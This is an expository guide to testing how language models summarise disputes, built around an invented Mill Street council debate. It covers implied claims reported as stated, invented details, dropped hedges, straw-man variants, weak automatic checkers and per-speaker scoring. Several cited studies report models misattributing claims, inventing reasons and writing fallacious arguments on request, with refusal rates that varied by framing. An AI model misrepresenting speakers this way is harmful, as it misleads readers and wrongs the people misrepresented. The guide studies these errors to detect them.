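Models tended to choose harsher readings than people did. In one scene, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another, a parent who had ignored a child's request for louder music asks, with a sheepish expression, for the volume to go down. People took this as a request to turn the music down, but the model chose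 an apology for not considering the child's love of music, which the word "sheepish" makes possible but unlikely. The same tendency would lead a model to report Ben's remark about the traffic count as an accusation against the council.

Instructions can reduce these errors in weaker models. Arai and Ren tried prompts that warned against hostile or overly strong readings, or that had the model work through the scene and the speaker's intention. The best prompt raised GPT-5 Nano's score on the whole dataset from 41% to 73%, but larger models' scores barely changed. Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, put a short summary of Grice's theory in the prompt and raised accuracy by up to 9.6 percentage points. Their prompt helps a model find implicatures but doesn't help it label them as implied. Anyone who adds it to a summarising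 tool should check whether the summaries then report more hints as statements.

Models make both kinds of error, taking a remark too literally and reading too much into it, when they classify real arguments. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026) gave models sentences about eight controversial topics and asked whether each was an argument for, an argument against or not an argument. GPT-5.2 agreed with the human labels 78% of the time. The researchers then sorted the errors of three of the strongest models: GPT-5.2, gpt-oss-120b and a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1.

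In 2,030 cases, the models took a factual statement too literally and missed its argument. One sentence cites a finding that students at schools without uniforms had higher self-perception scores. In a debate about uniforms, this is plainly a point against them, but gpt-oss-120b labeled it neutral. In 1,146 other cases, the models added context from the wider public debate that wasn't in the sentence. For example, the DeepSeek-trained model dismissed a sentence about using cloning to make more nutritious plants because the sentence didn't address the ethics of cloning humans or animals.

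More than half of the overly literal errors came from gpt-oss-120b. GPT-5.2 rarely missed the point of a statistic, but was among the models most prone to read arguments into neutral statements. In the death penalty debate, 43% of the three models' errors were neutral sentences read as opposition. Pietroń and colleagues suspect that models partly guess a speaker's side from the topic. In a report of a dispute, that guess would attribute to the speaker a position they never took.

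However, some of these "errors" are questionable. One sentence said that a change in the law had not appreciably altered the defects in death-penalty laws. The annotators labelled it neutral, but a reader could reasonably take it as criticism, as the models did. One annotator rechecked 442 abortion sentences on which GPT-5.2 had disagreed with the original labels, and judged 205 of them borderline. The annotator relabelled 90 of those 205, and 83 of the new labels agreed with GPT-5.2. This was a small pilot by one person on one topic, but it is a good reason to allow for disputed lines in an answer key.

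The labels also treat an implied stance as the correct answer. A model that classifies the uniform sentence as "against" is rightly marked correct, but a report that the speaker "said uniforms lower self-esteem" would still be wrong. To see whether models make that mistake, researchers have to read the reports models write.

### Plausible details in summaries

In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024), Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad asked GPT-4 and a smaller model, Alpaca-13B, to summarise everyday conversations. Two linguists then marked every phrase in the summaries that the conversation contradicted or didn't support. They found at least one such phrase in about 23% of GPT-4's summaries. An earlier study had found errors in fewer than 5% of a GPT model's news summaries.

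Many of the errors were plausible. In one conversation, Greg calls Betsy "honey", says he has to work late, and asks her to pick up Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary refers to "their son Johnny". That is probably right, but nobody in the conversation says whose child Johnny is. Ferracane and colleagues use the term *circumstantial inference* for a detail that the conversation only suggests but the summary states as fact. Such inferences made up about 38% of the errors in the two language models' summaries, but only 1% of the errors made by BART, an older and much smaller model. BART made cruder mistakes, such as getting a negation or a verb wrong.

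Ferracane and colleagues point out that a summary for outsiders may need circumstantial inferences, because people leave out what their listeners already know. Greg would sound odd if he told Betsy that Johnny was their son. But they also warn that the stakes depend on the setting, and that inferring diabetes from a patient's talk about blood sugar is riskier than inferring a family tie. Inferences about family ties can also be wrong. In another example, a summary calls Peyton the daughter of Cameron, who has called Peyton "Honey", but people also use that word for their partners.

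Not every circumstantial inference is an implicature. Greg wasn't trying to tell Betsy anything about Johnny's parents, whereas Ana clearly implied a link between the closure and the loss. "Ana said that the closure cost shops customers" therefore reports something she implied as if she had stated it. "Ana, a shopkeeper, said that some shops lost customers" adds something she didn't convey at all. Both would count as circumstantial inferences, but a tester can tell them apart using the answer key, which includes Ana's view of the closure but not her job. The tester should count them separately, because rewording can fix the error about the closure, while the claim about her job has to be removed.

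Ferracane and colleagues also found that the language models credited many claims to the wrong person. These misattributions made up 58% of the models' errors about who or what a phrase referred to, compared with 5% of BART's.

*Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), which classifies the failures of AI meeting assistants, describes similar faults in newer systems. These include turning a vague remark into a confident factual claim, presenting a tentative discussion as a decision, and supplying a reason that a participant never gave. In one example, an assistant attributes cost concerns to someone who had objected on aesthetic grounds. In a dispute, an invented reason can be worse than a missing one, because opponents will respond to an argument about cost that the person never made.

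Another reason to build the key from the transcript, rather than from a summary that a person wrote, is that a human summary can contain the same errors that the tester is looking for. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) found that human-written reference summaries of meetings scored only 80.8 out of 100 on faithfulness and 15.1 on completeness, and did worse overall than summaries by leading models.

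*Lost qualifiers*, like circumstantial inference, make a claim stronger than the speaker made it, but they do so by leaving words out. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about medical cannabis. According to the source article, there is good evidence that cannabis helps with chronic pain and some other conditions, but limited or no convincing evidence that it helps with depression, headaches and epilepsy. The summary reads "limited or no convincing evidence that it works". Almost all of those words are in the article, but the summary omits that they applied to depression, headaches and epilepsy.

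In the Mill Street dispute, a model would make the same mistake if it wrote "Ben said there is no evidence that the closure caused it", because this drops Ben's "I've seen". The results should list dropped hedges separately.

### Why automatic checkers miss these errors

Checking every report by hand is slow, so developers often use software to look for unsupported claims. Many of these tools rely on *textual entailment*. An entailment model estimates whether one text (the premise) supports another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. To check a summary, the tool uses the source as the premise and each summary sentence as a hypothesis. SummaC, a well-known example, compares each summary sentence with individual sentences or passages of the source and combines the results into one score.

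Other tools generate questions from the summary, try to answer them from the source, and compare those answers with the summary's. For "Ana said that some shops lost customers", such a tool might generate the question "Who said that some shops lost customers?" If the answer found in the source is not "Ana", or no answer is found, the summary loses points.

Neither method handles implicature well. Entailment is usually defined more loosely than logical proof, so that one text entails another if a typical reader of the first would conclude that the second is most likely true. A lenient entailment model may therefore accept the claim that the closure harmed shops, because most readers of Ana's remark would suspect the closure. The test would then miss that the report has turned a suspicion into a statement. A strict model would reject the claim, but it would probably also reject "Ana's question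 suggested that she was against extending the closure", which is a fair report. The tool can show whether the source supports a claim, but a tester needs to know whether the report describes that support correctly.

Comparing one sentence at a time makes this worse. Barb's "I have to work" does not entail that she turned down an invitation unless the comparison includes Alan's question. If a tool strips "Ana said that" from a sentence and checks only the rest, it tests whether the transcript supports the claim, not whether Ana made it.

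Ferracane and colleagues tested four tools of these two kinds on summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty summaries a tool catches and the share of good summaries it passes. Guessing gives 50%, and the four tools scored between 40% and 50%. Asking ChatGPT whether the summary was consistent with the conversation gave about 60%. The best method reached 70%. It used a separate prompt for each type of error, including one that defined circumstantial inference, and then asked ChatGPT to check each suspicious phrase again.

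Current models are better judges than those older tools, but they still disagree with people fairly often. For *Averaging Bias* (2026), an annotator checked 492 summary sentences against their sources without seeing the models' judgments. The most accurate judge, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of the sentences, depending on the dataset, and the least accurate disagreed on up to 29%. The judges only had to decide whether the source supported a sentence. Deciding whether a speaker stated or implied something requires a finer distinction and is probably no easier for them.

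People also disagree, and sometimes no answer is clearly right. Koupaee and colleagues asked professional linguists to look for *ambiguous* sentences in meeting summaries, which are faithful on one reasonable interpretation and unfaithful on another. The linguists marked 131 of 770 sentences (about 17%) as ambiguous. In 29% of those, the ambiguity came from reasoning that the summary left unstated. In one example, the source announces a street festival on 2 and 3 February, and the summary says that some streets will be closed on those dates. The conclusion is sensible, but the source doesn't mention closures.

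The linguists had difficulty even spotting the ambiguity. Their agreement was only about 0.40 on Cohen's kappa, and it rose to 0.73 after two experts reviewed the labels and settled the differences.

Koupaee and colleagues propose filtering out ambiguous sentences before judging faithfulness, so that a judge doesn't lose points for choosing one reasonable reading over another. This makes sense for comparing judges, but it is a poor idea for checking reports of disputes, because it would remove some of the sentences where a writer has drawn a conclusion without saying so. Many of these sentences are also easy to repair. A writer who says "The festival will probably close some streets" shows that somebody has drawn a conclusion, so readers don't have to wonder whether the source announced the closures.

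Their method of judging is more useful here. They have copies of a model argue, some starting from the view that the summary is faithful and others from the view that it isn't. On meeting summaries, this raised balanced accuracy from 68% for a single model to 75%. It caught more errors but also produced more false alarms, so it suits a first pass that a person will review. For a disputed line in a Mill Street report, a tester could ask for the best case that Ana stated the claim and the best case that she only implied it, with the words that support each.

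### A test to run on Mill Street

A useful test has to show whether a model misinterpreted the speaker or interpreted the speaker correctly but labelled an implied claim as stated. It should also show whether the model was responding to the speaker's words or to what people usually say about the topic. The ImplicatureX design can show both with two changes: the model writes a report, and it can answer that a claim was implied but not said.

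The version for Ana is set in a meeting about whether to extend the trial closure, and Ben's two sentences stay the same throughout. The test leaves out Ana's question, "Is that what we want for the whole town?", because it would still suggest a link even after she had said she wasn't claiming one.

| Version | What Ana says | What a fair report can say about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Implied | "Some shops on Mill Street lost customers during the trial closure." | She suggested that the closure had something to do with it. |
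| Stated | "The trial closure cost some shops on Mill Street customers." | She said that the closure cost some shops customers. |
| Withdrawn | The implied version, plus "I don't mean to imply that the closure caused it." | She said that she was not blaming the closure. |
| Undercut | The implied version, plus "Shops on the open streets lost just as many." | Nothing, though it should include the comparison. |
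| Irrelevant addition | The implied version, plus "I was down there on Tuesday." | The same as for the implied version. |

The stated version catches a model that avoids errors by never reporting a causal claim. The withdrawn version explicitly cancels the implication, while the undercut version requires the model to infer that the comparison weakens the case against the closure. The irrelevant addition shows whether any extra sentence changes the report. Another useful test reverses the facts, so that some shops *gained* customers. If the model still reports that Ana is worried about harm to shops, it is probably writing what opponents of road closures usually say.

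The steps are as follows.

1. **Write the keys.** Make an answer key for every version before running the model, with at least two people labelling the claims. Use many disputes on different topics. With 50 reports, a measured error rate near one half could easily be off by 14 percentage points, and with 200 by about 7.

2. **Ask for the report first.** Use the prompt that the real tool will use, and start a new session for each version so that the model can't compare them. Run each one several times, since both the wording of the prompt and chance affect the output.

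3. **Ask about the claims separately.** In another new session, give the model the transcript and the claim that the closure cost some shops customers. Ask whether Ana stated it, implied it, withdrew it or did none of these. Then show only the topic of the meeting, without the transcript, and ask again with "can't tell" as an extra option. Any answer other than "can't tell" is a guess.

4. **Sort the wording of the reports.** "Said", "claimed", "argued" and "warned" present a claim as stated, while "implied" and "hinted" present it as implied. Some verbs need a rule in advance. "Suggested" can mean either "hinted" or "proposed", and "Ana linked the closure to the loss" could describe a statement or a hint. "Pointed out" and "noted" go further than "said", because they also present the claim as true.

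5. **Check the scorer.** If a model does the sorting, give it one claim at a time with the key and make it quote the words it relies on. A person should recheck a random sample, including reports that the model passed. The annotators' instructions in *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a set of error categories for summaries of conversations, include a rule worth copying: a summary should stay faithful to the conversation even where the conversation gets the facts wrong. Whether the closure really hurt the shops has no bearing on the score.

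Comparing the answers from step 3 with the reports separates the two failures. Suppose the model classifies Ana's claim as implied, but its report of the same version reads "Ana said that shops lost customers because of the closure." The model identified the implication correctly but reported it as a statement. A clearer instruction may fix this, such as "Write 'said' only for what speakers stated, mark anything implied as implied, and keep their hedges." If the model classifies the claim as stated, the problem is more basic, and telling it to write "said" only for statements won't help much.

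Errors on the withdrawn version are the most serious, because reporting that "Ana blamed the closure" contradicts her there, whereas in the implied version it only exaggerates what she said. If the model makes this error on the withdrawn version and also picks "stated" or "implied" when it sees only the topic, it is probably guessing her position from what it expects her to say.

The same approach works for Ben's remark that the council's traffic count stopped in March. One version can add "The contract had run out", and another can replace the remark with an open accusation: "The council stopped its traffic count in March to hide the results." A good report mentions an accusation only in the second case. The comparison matters because of the harsh readings that Arai and Ren found, and because a model that has learned to avoid all accusations would appear accurate on the original dispute.

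For the implied versions, the main figure is the share of implied claims that the model reports as stated. Suppose a tester runs 100 disputes, each with one clearly implied claim. The model leaves the claim out of 30 reports, labels it as implied in 50 and presents it as stated in 20. The error rate is 20% of all reports, but 29% of the 70 that mention the claim. Both rates are worth giving, because a model can lower the first by leaving out more claims.

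Precision scores can't replace this count. Strict precision is the share of a report's attributed claims that the speaker stated, and lenient precision also accepts those the speaker implied. Report B does badly on both, scoring 0 out of 4 on strict precision and 2 out of 4 on lenient. But adding to Report A that Ana's question "suggested that she was against extending the closure" would make the report fairer to her while lowering its strict precision from 3 out of 3 to 3 out of 4. The score would drop by the same amount if the new sentence wrongly read "Ana said that she was against extending the closure", so distinguishing the two sentences requires checking their wording.

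After changing the prompt, the tester should run all the versions again and check for omissions as well as errors. "Ana said that some shops lost customers during the trial closure" is accurate in the implied version. If the new prompt makes the model write only sentences like that, the results will no longer show the errors, but the model's reports will omit why Ana brought up the shops.

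## Testing for straw men

According to Report B, Ben denied that shops lost customers. Changing "denied" to "hinted" would not fix this, because Ben neither said nor hinted it. The report replaces his position with one that is easier to attack. To catch this, a tester has to compare the content of the reported position with what Ben actually claimed, as well as check how firmly the report words it.

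### Three kinds of straw man

The textbook straw man distorts something an opponent did say. In *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), the philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey give an example about job interviews at a philosophy conference. Philo says that many people want to amend the system because it is expensive, inconvenient and stressful. Sophia replies that it would be a mistake to abandon the system completely, although nobody had proposed doing so.

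Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin described a second kind of straw man, later called the *weak man*, in *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006). Someone commits it by refuting the weakest opponent, or an opponent's weakest argument, and treating that as a refutation of the whole side. In Aikin and Casey's example, Serenity gives three reasons for buying local food: it needs less petroleum-based fertiliser, it travels less far, and it supports local farms. Archer disputes only the fuel saved on transport, then declares the whole movement "loco". Even if he is right about the fuel, he hasn't answered her other two reasons.

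A *hollow man* is an invented opponent. Aikin and Casey quote a 2012 newspaper column in which Peggy Noonan wrote that "some left-wing men" think their support for abortion rights entitles them to insult women in public life, without naming anyone who did. Phrases like "some say" often signal a hollow man, since they identify no one who could object to the description.

The weak man is hard to test for because every sentence in the report may be accurate. Suppose the only line about Ben is "Ben noted that the council's traffic count stopped in March." He did say that, but the report omits his main point, that he has seen no evidence about the cause. Anyone can now answer him by pointing out that a traffic count doesn't measure customers.

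Hollow men, which are invented views attributed to unnamed people, need a different check. A model summarizing a consultation might write, "Some residents want every street in town closed to cars." The wording doesn't show whether the view is invented, because "some residents" is often the only practical way to describe hundreds of people. The tester should look for at least one response that takes this view and, if there is none, conclude that the model made it up.

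Aikin and Casey don't regard every straw man as a fallacy. They think the fault lies in using the weak version to shut down the discussion and make the opponent look incompetent. A music teacher who tells a student that she sounds like a tortured cat is exaggerating to make a point about her intonation, and the student can recognize the exaggeration because she knows how she played. A reporter has less freedom to exaggerate because people reading a summary don't know what the participants said.

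### How reporting produces them

Macagno and Walton, in *Interpreting Straw Man Argumentation* (2017), treat straw men as quotations or reports that lead to a distorted interpretation of the original words. They measure the distortion by the inferences it requires. Reaching the distorted position from the speaker's words takes more inferences, and weaker ones, than reaching what the speaker presumably meant.

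Ben's remark that "the count stopped in March" shows the difference. A reader can infer from it in one step that "the evidence is incomplete". To infer that "the council is hiding data", the reader has to assume that somebody at the council decided to stop the traffic count, that they did so because of what it would show, and that Ben believes this and wanted his listeners to realise it.

The distortion can affect any part of an argument, as three short examples in Walton and Macagno's later paper show:

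- **The conclusion.** A citizen wants to ban beer and wine advertising on radio and television because it encourages teenagers to drink. An industry representative replies that you can't get people to give up drinking.
- **A premise.** Someone criticises government policy by citing several studies, including a recent one. The reply mocks them for relying on just one study.
- **The link between them.** Someone explains that a motion won a majority but failed because there was no quorum. The reply laments that majority rule no longer applies in parliament, as if the rule had no exceptions.

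A summariser could easily make the second error just by trying to be brief. For example, it might shorten "a number of studies, including one published recently" to "a recent study", which makes the speaker's case seem to depend on a single paper.

Quotation marks can make a straw man worse. In a 2011 article, Walton and Macagno describe quotations as "reminders of past commitments", so an altered quotation attributes to the speaker a commitment they never made. In 2015, India's telecoms regulator published a discussion paper with a text box that purported to quote *The Economist* on net neutrality, the equal treatment of all internet traffic. The campaign group SaveTheInternet.in set the box beside the two original articles in a table. It used different colours to mark arguments the regulator had inserted, passages it had silently removed, and industry opinions it had presented as the magazine's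 own. The campaigners were a party to the dispute, but their table let readers check the accusation. A tester can mark up a model's report in the same way.

### Why readers miss them

People have to understand an argument before they can judge it, and Oswald and Lewiński think straw men take advantage of this. Their main example comes from the Swiss parliament in 2008. Carlo Sommaruga had proposed legally rehabilitating the Swiss volunteers who fought against Franco in the Spanish Civil War, most of whom Switzerland had prosecuted for serving in a foreign army. Oskar Freysinger said George Orwell had noticed that these fighters wanted a Stalinist regime. He then asked whether Sommaruga wanted to rehabilitate people who had fought one totalitarian regime to replace it with another.

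To understand the question, listeners have to assume that Stalinism was totalitarian. Most people today believe that, so they assume it without noticing. But the argument also depends on the volunteers having seen Stalinism that way in the 1930s, and Oswald and Lewiński argue that the volunteers could not have. Meanwhile, the question directs attention to whether Sommaruga will defend himself.

They claim that Stalin's rule had not yet become totalitarian in the 1930s, which is debatable because the decade included a catastrophic famine and the Great Terror. They need only the weaker claim that many volunteers didn't know or didn't believe the worst. Still, the example shows that whether something is a straw man can depend on facts outside the transcript, which a tester may have to look up.

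Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald (2019), in *What makes a straw man acceptable*, ran three experiments in French on how wording affects readers' reactions to straw men. In the first, readers found a straw man more acceptable when it distorted a speaker's supporting argument than when it distorted the speaker's main position. In the second, they found it less acceptable when *puisque* ("since"), which signals that a claim comes from the other speaker, introduced the distorted claim than when the claim followed the rest of the reply as a separate sentence.

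The third experiment compared distortions of what a speaker had said with distortions of what the speaker had implied. One speaker says that having a child brings a lot of financial costs. A reply that turns this into "financial ruin" stays close to the original words, while "it's only about the money" draws a conclusion from them. Readers more easily accepted distortions of what the speaker had said.

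Schumann (2022), in *Do People Perceive the Disagreement in Straw Man Fallacies*, notes that participants in research on straw men consistently agreed less with someone who used one than with someone who didn't, so they weren't simply fooled. In her own experiments, participants also easily noticed that the person using the straw man disagreed with the opponent.

Experiments in which participants noticed straw men probably overstate how often readers would notice them in practice. The participants read short dialogues in which the original statement came just before the distorted one. Someone who reads only a model's summary has no original statement to compare it with.

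The results also suggest that testers should check the reasons a report attributes to each speaker as carefully as the conclusions, and shouldn't take familiar wording as a sign of accuracy. For example, "Ben denied that shops lost customers" sounds right partly because "shops" and "lost customers" appear in the transcript, although Ana said them.

### Two questions for each reported position

For every position that a report attributes to a speaker, the tester should ask:

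1. Does it go beyond the speaker's commitments in the answer key?
2. Is it easier to attack than the speaker's real position?

A textbook straw man gets a yes to both questions. The first question condenses a nine-step procedure by Walton and Macagno, in which someone identifies the claim under attack, searches for the original wording, and decides whether the two are close enough. If nobody can find the wording, the person who attributed the claim has to produce some. Walton and Macagno call deciding how close is close enough the central problem, and don't claim to have solved it. The answer key makes this problem more manageable because its writers settled what the speaker was committed to before they saw the report.

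The second question is easiest to answer when the attributed claim is a stronger version of the real one. "All the shops on Mill Street lost customers" can't be true unless "some shops lost customers" is true. So anything that refutes the "some" claim also refutes the "all" claim, but one shop that kept its customers refutes only the "all" claim. The website Fallacy Files also notes that a single counterexample can defeat a claim that begins with "all" or "no".

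When neither claim is a stronger version of the other, the tester can write down the least evidence that would disprove each. The example below does this for "Ben denied that shops lost customers".

The report attributes a claim to Ben that goes beyond his commitments and conflicts with his own words. In the key, he says he has seen no evidence that the closure caused the loss, and a note records that he took the loss itself for granted.

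*Is it easier to attack?* Yes. If he denied that any shop lost customers, one shop's accounts would prove him wrong, and if he meant only that shops in general didn't, the accounts of several would. Answering what he actually said requires evidence that separates the effect of the closure from that of the weather or a new supermarket, such as a comparison with similar streets that stayed open.

The same two questions sort other possible lines in a Mill Street report:

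| Line in the report | Beyond the key? | Easier to attack? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ben denied that shops lost customers." | Yes | Yes | Straw man |
| "Some residents want every street closed to cars." | Yes, nobody said it | Yes | Hollow man |
| "Ben noted that the traffic count stopped in March," with nothing else about him | No | Yes | Weak man |
| "Ben called for a study comparing Mill Street with streets that stayed open." | Yes | No | Over-charitable |
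| "Ben said he had seen no evidence that the closure caused the loss." | No | No | Fair |

Report B's claim that Ana blamed the closure already counts as an implied claim presented as stated, so adding a row for it as a straw man would count the same error twice.

Two people should answer both questions separately, because people often disagree about what counts as a straw man. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied the phrase "X rather than Y" in papers on language technology. They asked four researchers whether the rejected Y was a straw man, meaning a position that no competent author in the field would seriously defend. For about 40 uses that one of them had earlier marked as annoying, the share judged to be straw men ranged from 14% to 71%, depending on the judge. Language models agreed with the researchers no better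 than the researchers agreed with each other.

Those coders had to guess what a whole field would defend. A tester with an answer key has one speaker's words to check, so testers should agree more often on the first question. The second question still depends on judgment, so it helps to write down the evidence that would defeat each claim. Two testers who disagree can then see whether they differ about the facts or about what the line means.

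### Why intent doesn't matter here

Some definitions of the straw man mention a purpose. One textbook that Walton and Macagno quote says the arguer distorts the argument "for the purpose of more easily attacking it". Another requires only that someone attributes a position to an opponent, that the opponent's real position is different, and that the criticism treats the attributed position as the real one. Someone could meet all three conditions by mistake.

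The second kind of definition suits models better because a tester can't observe a model's purpose, if it has one, and Ben has to disown the same position whatever produced it. Oswald and Lewiński point out that a speaker's intention doesn't affect how hearers process a fallacy.

A harder objection is that a summary doesn't attack anyone. Schumann requires both a misrepresentation and an attempt to refute the opponent, so Report B isn't a straw man until somebody uses it in an argument. But that person may be arguing in good faith and not know that Ben never said what the report attributes to him. It is better to catch the error before then, even if it shouldn't strictly be called a straw man yet.

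Intent matters for deciding whom to blame, and a consistent pattern of errors may help to find the cause. Random errors would presumably strengthen some positions and weaken others. If the model mostly weakens positions, or weakens only one side's, the tester should look for a cause in the prompt or the training.

### What fallacy benchmarks measure instead

Several benchmarks test whether models can recognise fallacies, but their scores are not necessarily good evidence about straw men. The best known include LOGIC, with 2,449 examples of 13 types of fallacy, and MAFALDA, which merges five earlier datasets into a scheme of 23 types. *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) reports that even strong language models scored below 0.15 out of 1 on MAFALDA's detailed classification.

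A low score like that doesn't show whether models misrepresent people, and neither would a high one. Recognising a fallacy in someone else's text is a different task from writing a fair report, and the classifier's input often lacks the information needed to identify a straw man. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) brought 46 argumentation tasks into a common format. In one of its two tasks on detecting types of fallacy, which uses the LOGIC data, the model receives only a conclusion, and in the other only a unit of an argument. Neither input includes a separate statement of the position under attack.

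Suppose the model is given only this sentence: "It's absurd to say that no shop lost a single customer." This is a fair reply if Ben said that no shop lost a single customer, but a straw man if he asked for evidence about the cause. Without what Ben said, the model can only guess the label from cues such as "absurd" and "no shop". A model could learn these cues well enough to get a good score and still fail to detect that a report had changed Ben's position.

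A test for straw men should show the model the original argument and the attack together, and use each attack twice, once with an argument it answers fairly and once with one it distorts. A model that gives both pairs the same label isn't comparing the attack with the argument. Anyone planning to use a model to check reports for straw men should run this test first.

Kanke's own benchmark concerns fallacies that models write. He asked four models to respond to 80 claims with one of three diversions: pointing to someone else's wrongdoing (whataboutism), attacking the person (ad hominem), or changing the subject (red herring). Across the 23,990 responses, refusals depended much more on the wording of the request than on the claim. GPT-5.5 refused nearly every time when the request began "I'm running a political campaign", but never when it asked for examples to teach debating students. Claude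 Opus 4.7 refused 85% of the political requests and under 1% of the teaching ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 hardly ever refused.

DeflectBench doesn't test straw men, and its results don't readily apply to them. The three diversions it tests all avoid the opponent's claim, while a straw man appears to answer it. The models were also following instructions to argue badly, whereas someone who asks for a fair summary needs to know what a model does when nobody has asked it to mislead.

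Zamaraeva and colleagues come closer to that, since they had models write papers without asking for any fallacies. In human-written papers from 2019, 42% of the "rather than" phrases presented the rejected alternative negatively. In papers by GPT-6-sol, 73% did, although GPT-6-sol also did the rating. Papers by three Claude models presented the alternatives no more negatively than the real papers whose titles and abstracts the models started from. So some models may tend to bring up weak alternatives just to reject them, but these alternatives are seldom the views of a named person.

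### How much direct evidence there is

None of these studies measures how often a model weakens a named speaker's position when it reports a dispute, or asks people who hold a position whether they accept a model's account of it. The most relevant evidence is indirect. Models sometimes choose harsher readings of a question than people do, read opposition into neutral sentences about the death penalty, and invent reasons for a participant's objection in a meeting. Each of these errors could produce a straw man.

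Testers need to measure the rate of straw men for the model and the kind of dispute they care about. If straw men are rare, this takes many reports. A tester who finds none in 100 independent reports can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 reports with no straw men.

Asking people who hold the position is a useful second check. Ben's allies could read several short accounts of his view, some by the model and some by people who share it, without knowing which are which. If they reject the model's accounts much more often than the others, the tester should find out why. But their approval can't replace the answer key, because people may reject an accurate account that is unflattering or accept an inaccurate one that makes their side sound better.

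### Making a position too good

Aikin and Casey call this second error an *iron man*, a version of someone's position that is stronger than the one they put forward. In 2012 the interviewer Lesley Stahl asked the Republican congressman Eric Cantor how his party's opposition to tax rises fitted with Ronald Reagan's record of raising taxes. Cantor falsely denied that Reagan had raised taxes. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that tax rates had fallen overall under Reagan, and accused Stahl of dishonesty. The blogger's claim was easier to defend, but it wasn't Cantor's, and it made Stahl's accurate question look like a mistake.

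A model that summarizes one participant's case too generously can also misrepresent another's. Suppose a model writes, "Ana presented evidence that the closure had reduced trade. Ben said that he had seen no evidence of this." If Ana presented no such evidence, the summary wrongly makes Ben look as if he is ignoring it. A tester who checks only whether positions have become weaker would pass the sentence about Ana and might miss its effect on Ben.

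There are good reasons to improve an opponent's argument. Aikin and Casey mention that people learn more from testing their views against the best available case, and that charitable interpretation can help underrepresented groups get a hearing. It can also help students such as Alfredo. When he objects that nobody could choose principles of justice without knowing anything about themselves, his professor restates the objection as a point about how social relations make us who we are. Alfredo probably didn't mean that, but he learns how to develop his idea.

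In *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue*, Aikin and Casey (2016) argue that improving an argument goes wrong in four situations: when the argument is unlikely to be relevant or successful even after repair, when the repair would take time that more important issues need, when it would encourage more bad arguments, and when it makes earlier critics look as if they had attacked a straw man. The fourth matters most for a report of a dispute, because the report usually includes the critics too. Aikin and Casey use the difference between good and bad improvements to mark the limits of open-mindedness.

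Oswald and Lewiński go further and deny that arguers generally owe each other charity. In their view, a critic may choose an unfavourable interpretation as long as it is plausible in context. Some settings require more charity or precision than others, and politicians from rival parties can expect little charity from each other.

That seems reasonable for a critic whose opponent can reply, but not for a reporter, since Ben can't interrupt the summary to correct it. The same problem counts against generous rewriting. If a professor improves Alfredo's argument, Alfredo can say, "That isn't what I meant," but readers of a report will take the improved version as his.

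A reporter should put accuracy first and be charitable to the speakers only within the limits of what they said. Removing false starts, repetition and bad grammar is fine because it doesn't change what anyone claimed. If a remark has two plausible meanings, the report can give both or keep the original wording, but it shouldn't present the more sensible meaning as the only one. Adding a better argument is acceptable only if readers can see who added it. For example, "Ben said he had seen no evidence that the closure caused the loss" reports Ben's view. "A comparison with streets that stayed open would help to settle this" may be the most useful sentence in the summary, but it belongs in a separate note under the reporter's name.

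## Scoring attribution, omission and balance across a whole debate

Checking a report of two speakers against an answer key takes a few minutes. A debate in the European Parliament can have dozens of speakers, so researchers usually score summaries of such debates automatically. The most widely used scores measure how similar two texts are, so a report can score well even if it misstates who said what.

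### Why similarity is a poor guide

*ROUGE* (2004) is a set of measures that count the words and word sequences a machine-written summary shares with summaries by people. One of these, ROUGE-2, counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. "Some shops lost customers" contains three pairs, and "Some shops lost trade" matches two of them. "Several businesses had fewer visitors" matches none, although it means nearly the same thing.

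*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) was designed to give credit for paraphrase. In one of the paper's examples, the reference text is "people like foreign cars", and older word-matching measures give "people like visiting places abroad" a higher score than "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. It then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text. The average similarity over the summary's words is the precision score P, and the average over the source's words is the recall score R. The usual headline figure is F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

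They tested the measure on translations and image captions, where there are no speakers to mix up. To see what happens in a debate, Cunningham and colleagues made up a short one. John strongly supports spending more money on doughnuts, Paul thinks the proposal is a waste of money, and Ringo wants to spend the money on pastries. They scored four summaries:

| Summary | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore, whole debate | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
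|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, close to the original wording | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's opinions reversed | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Legitimate paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

On the whole debate, BERTScore scores the summary with reversed opinions at 0.72 and the legitimate paraphrase at only 0.62. Reversing the opinions keeps almost all of the summary's words, so they still match well.

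Similarity scores can miss plain falsehoods too. *MedMeta* (2026) used BERTScore on conclusions that models drew from medical studies. Gemini Flash 2.5's sound conclusions averaged 0.855 and its false ones 0.845, while Qwen3 8B's false conclusions scored slightly higher than its sound ones. Raw BERTScores also tend to fall in a narrow range, so 0.85 indicates less similarity than it seems to. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues suggest rescaling the scores against the average for pairs of unrelated sentences, which makes them easier to read but doesn't change how summaries rank.

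### Scoring one speaker at a time

The last column of the table comes from a method that Cunningham and colleagues designed to penalise wrong attribution. It has four steps:

1. **Extract.** Give a model the summary and the name of one speaker. The model writes down the issues, positions, arguments and proposals that the summary attributes to that speaker.
2. **Compare.** Use BERTScore to compare this extract with the speaker's own speech, rather than with the whole debate.
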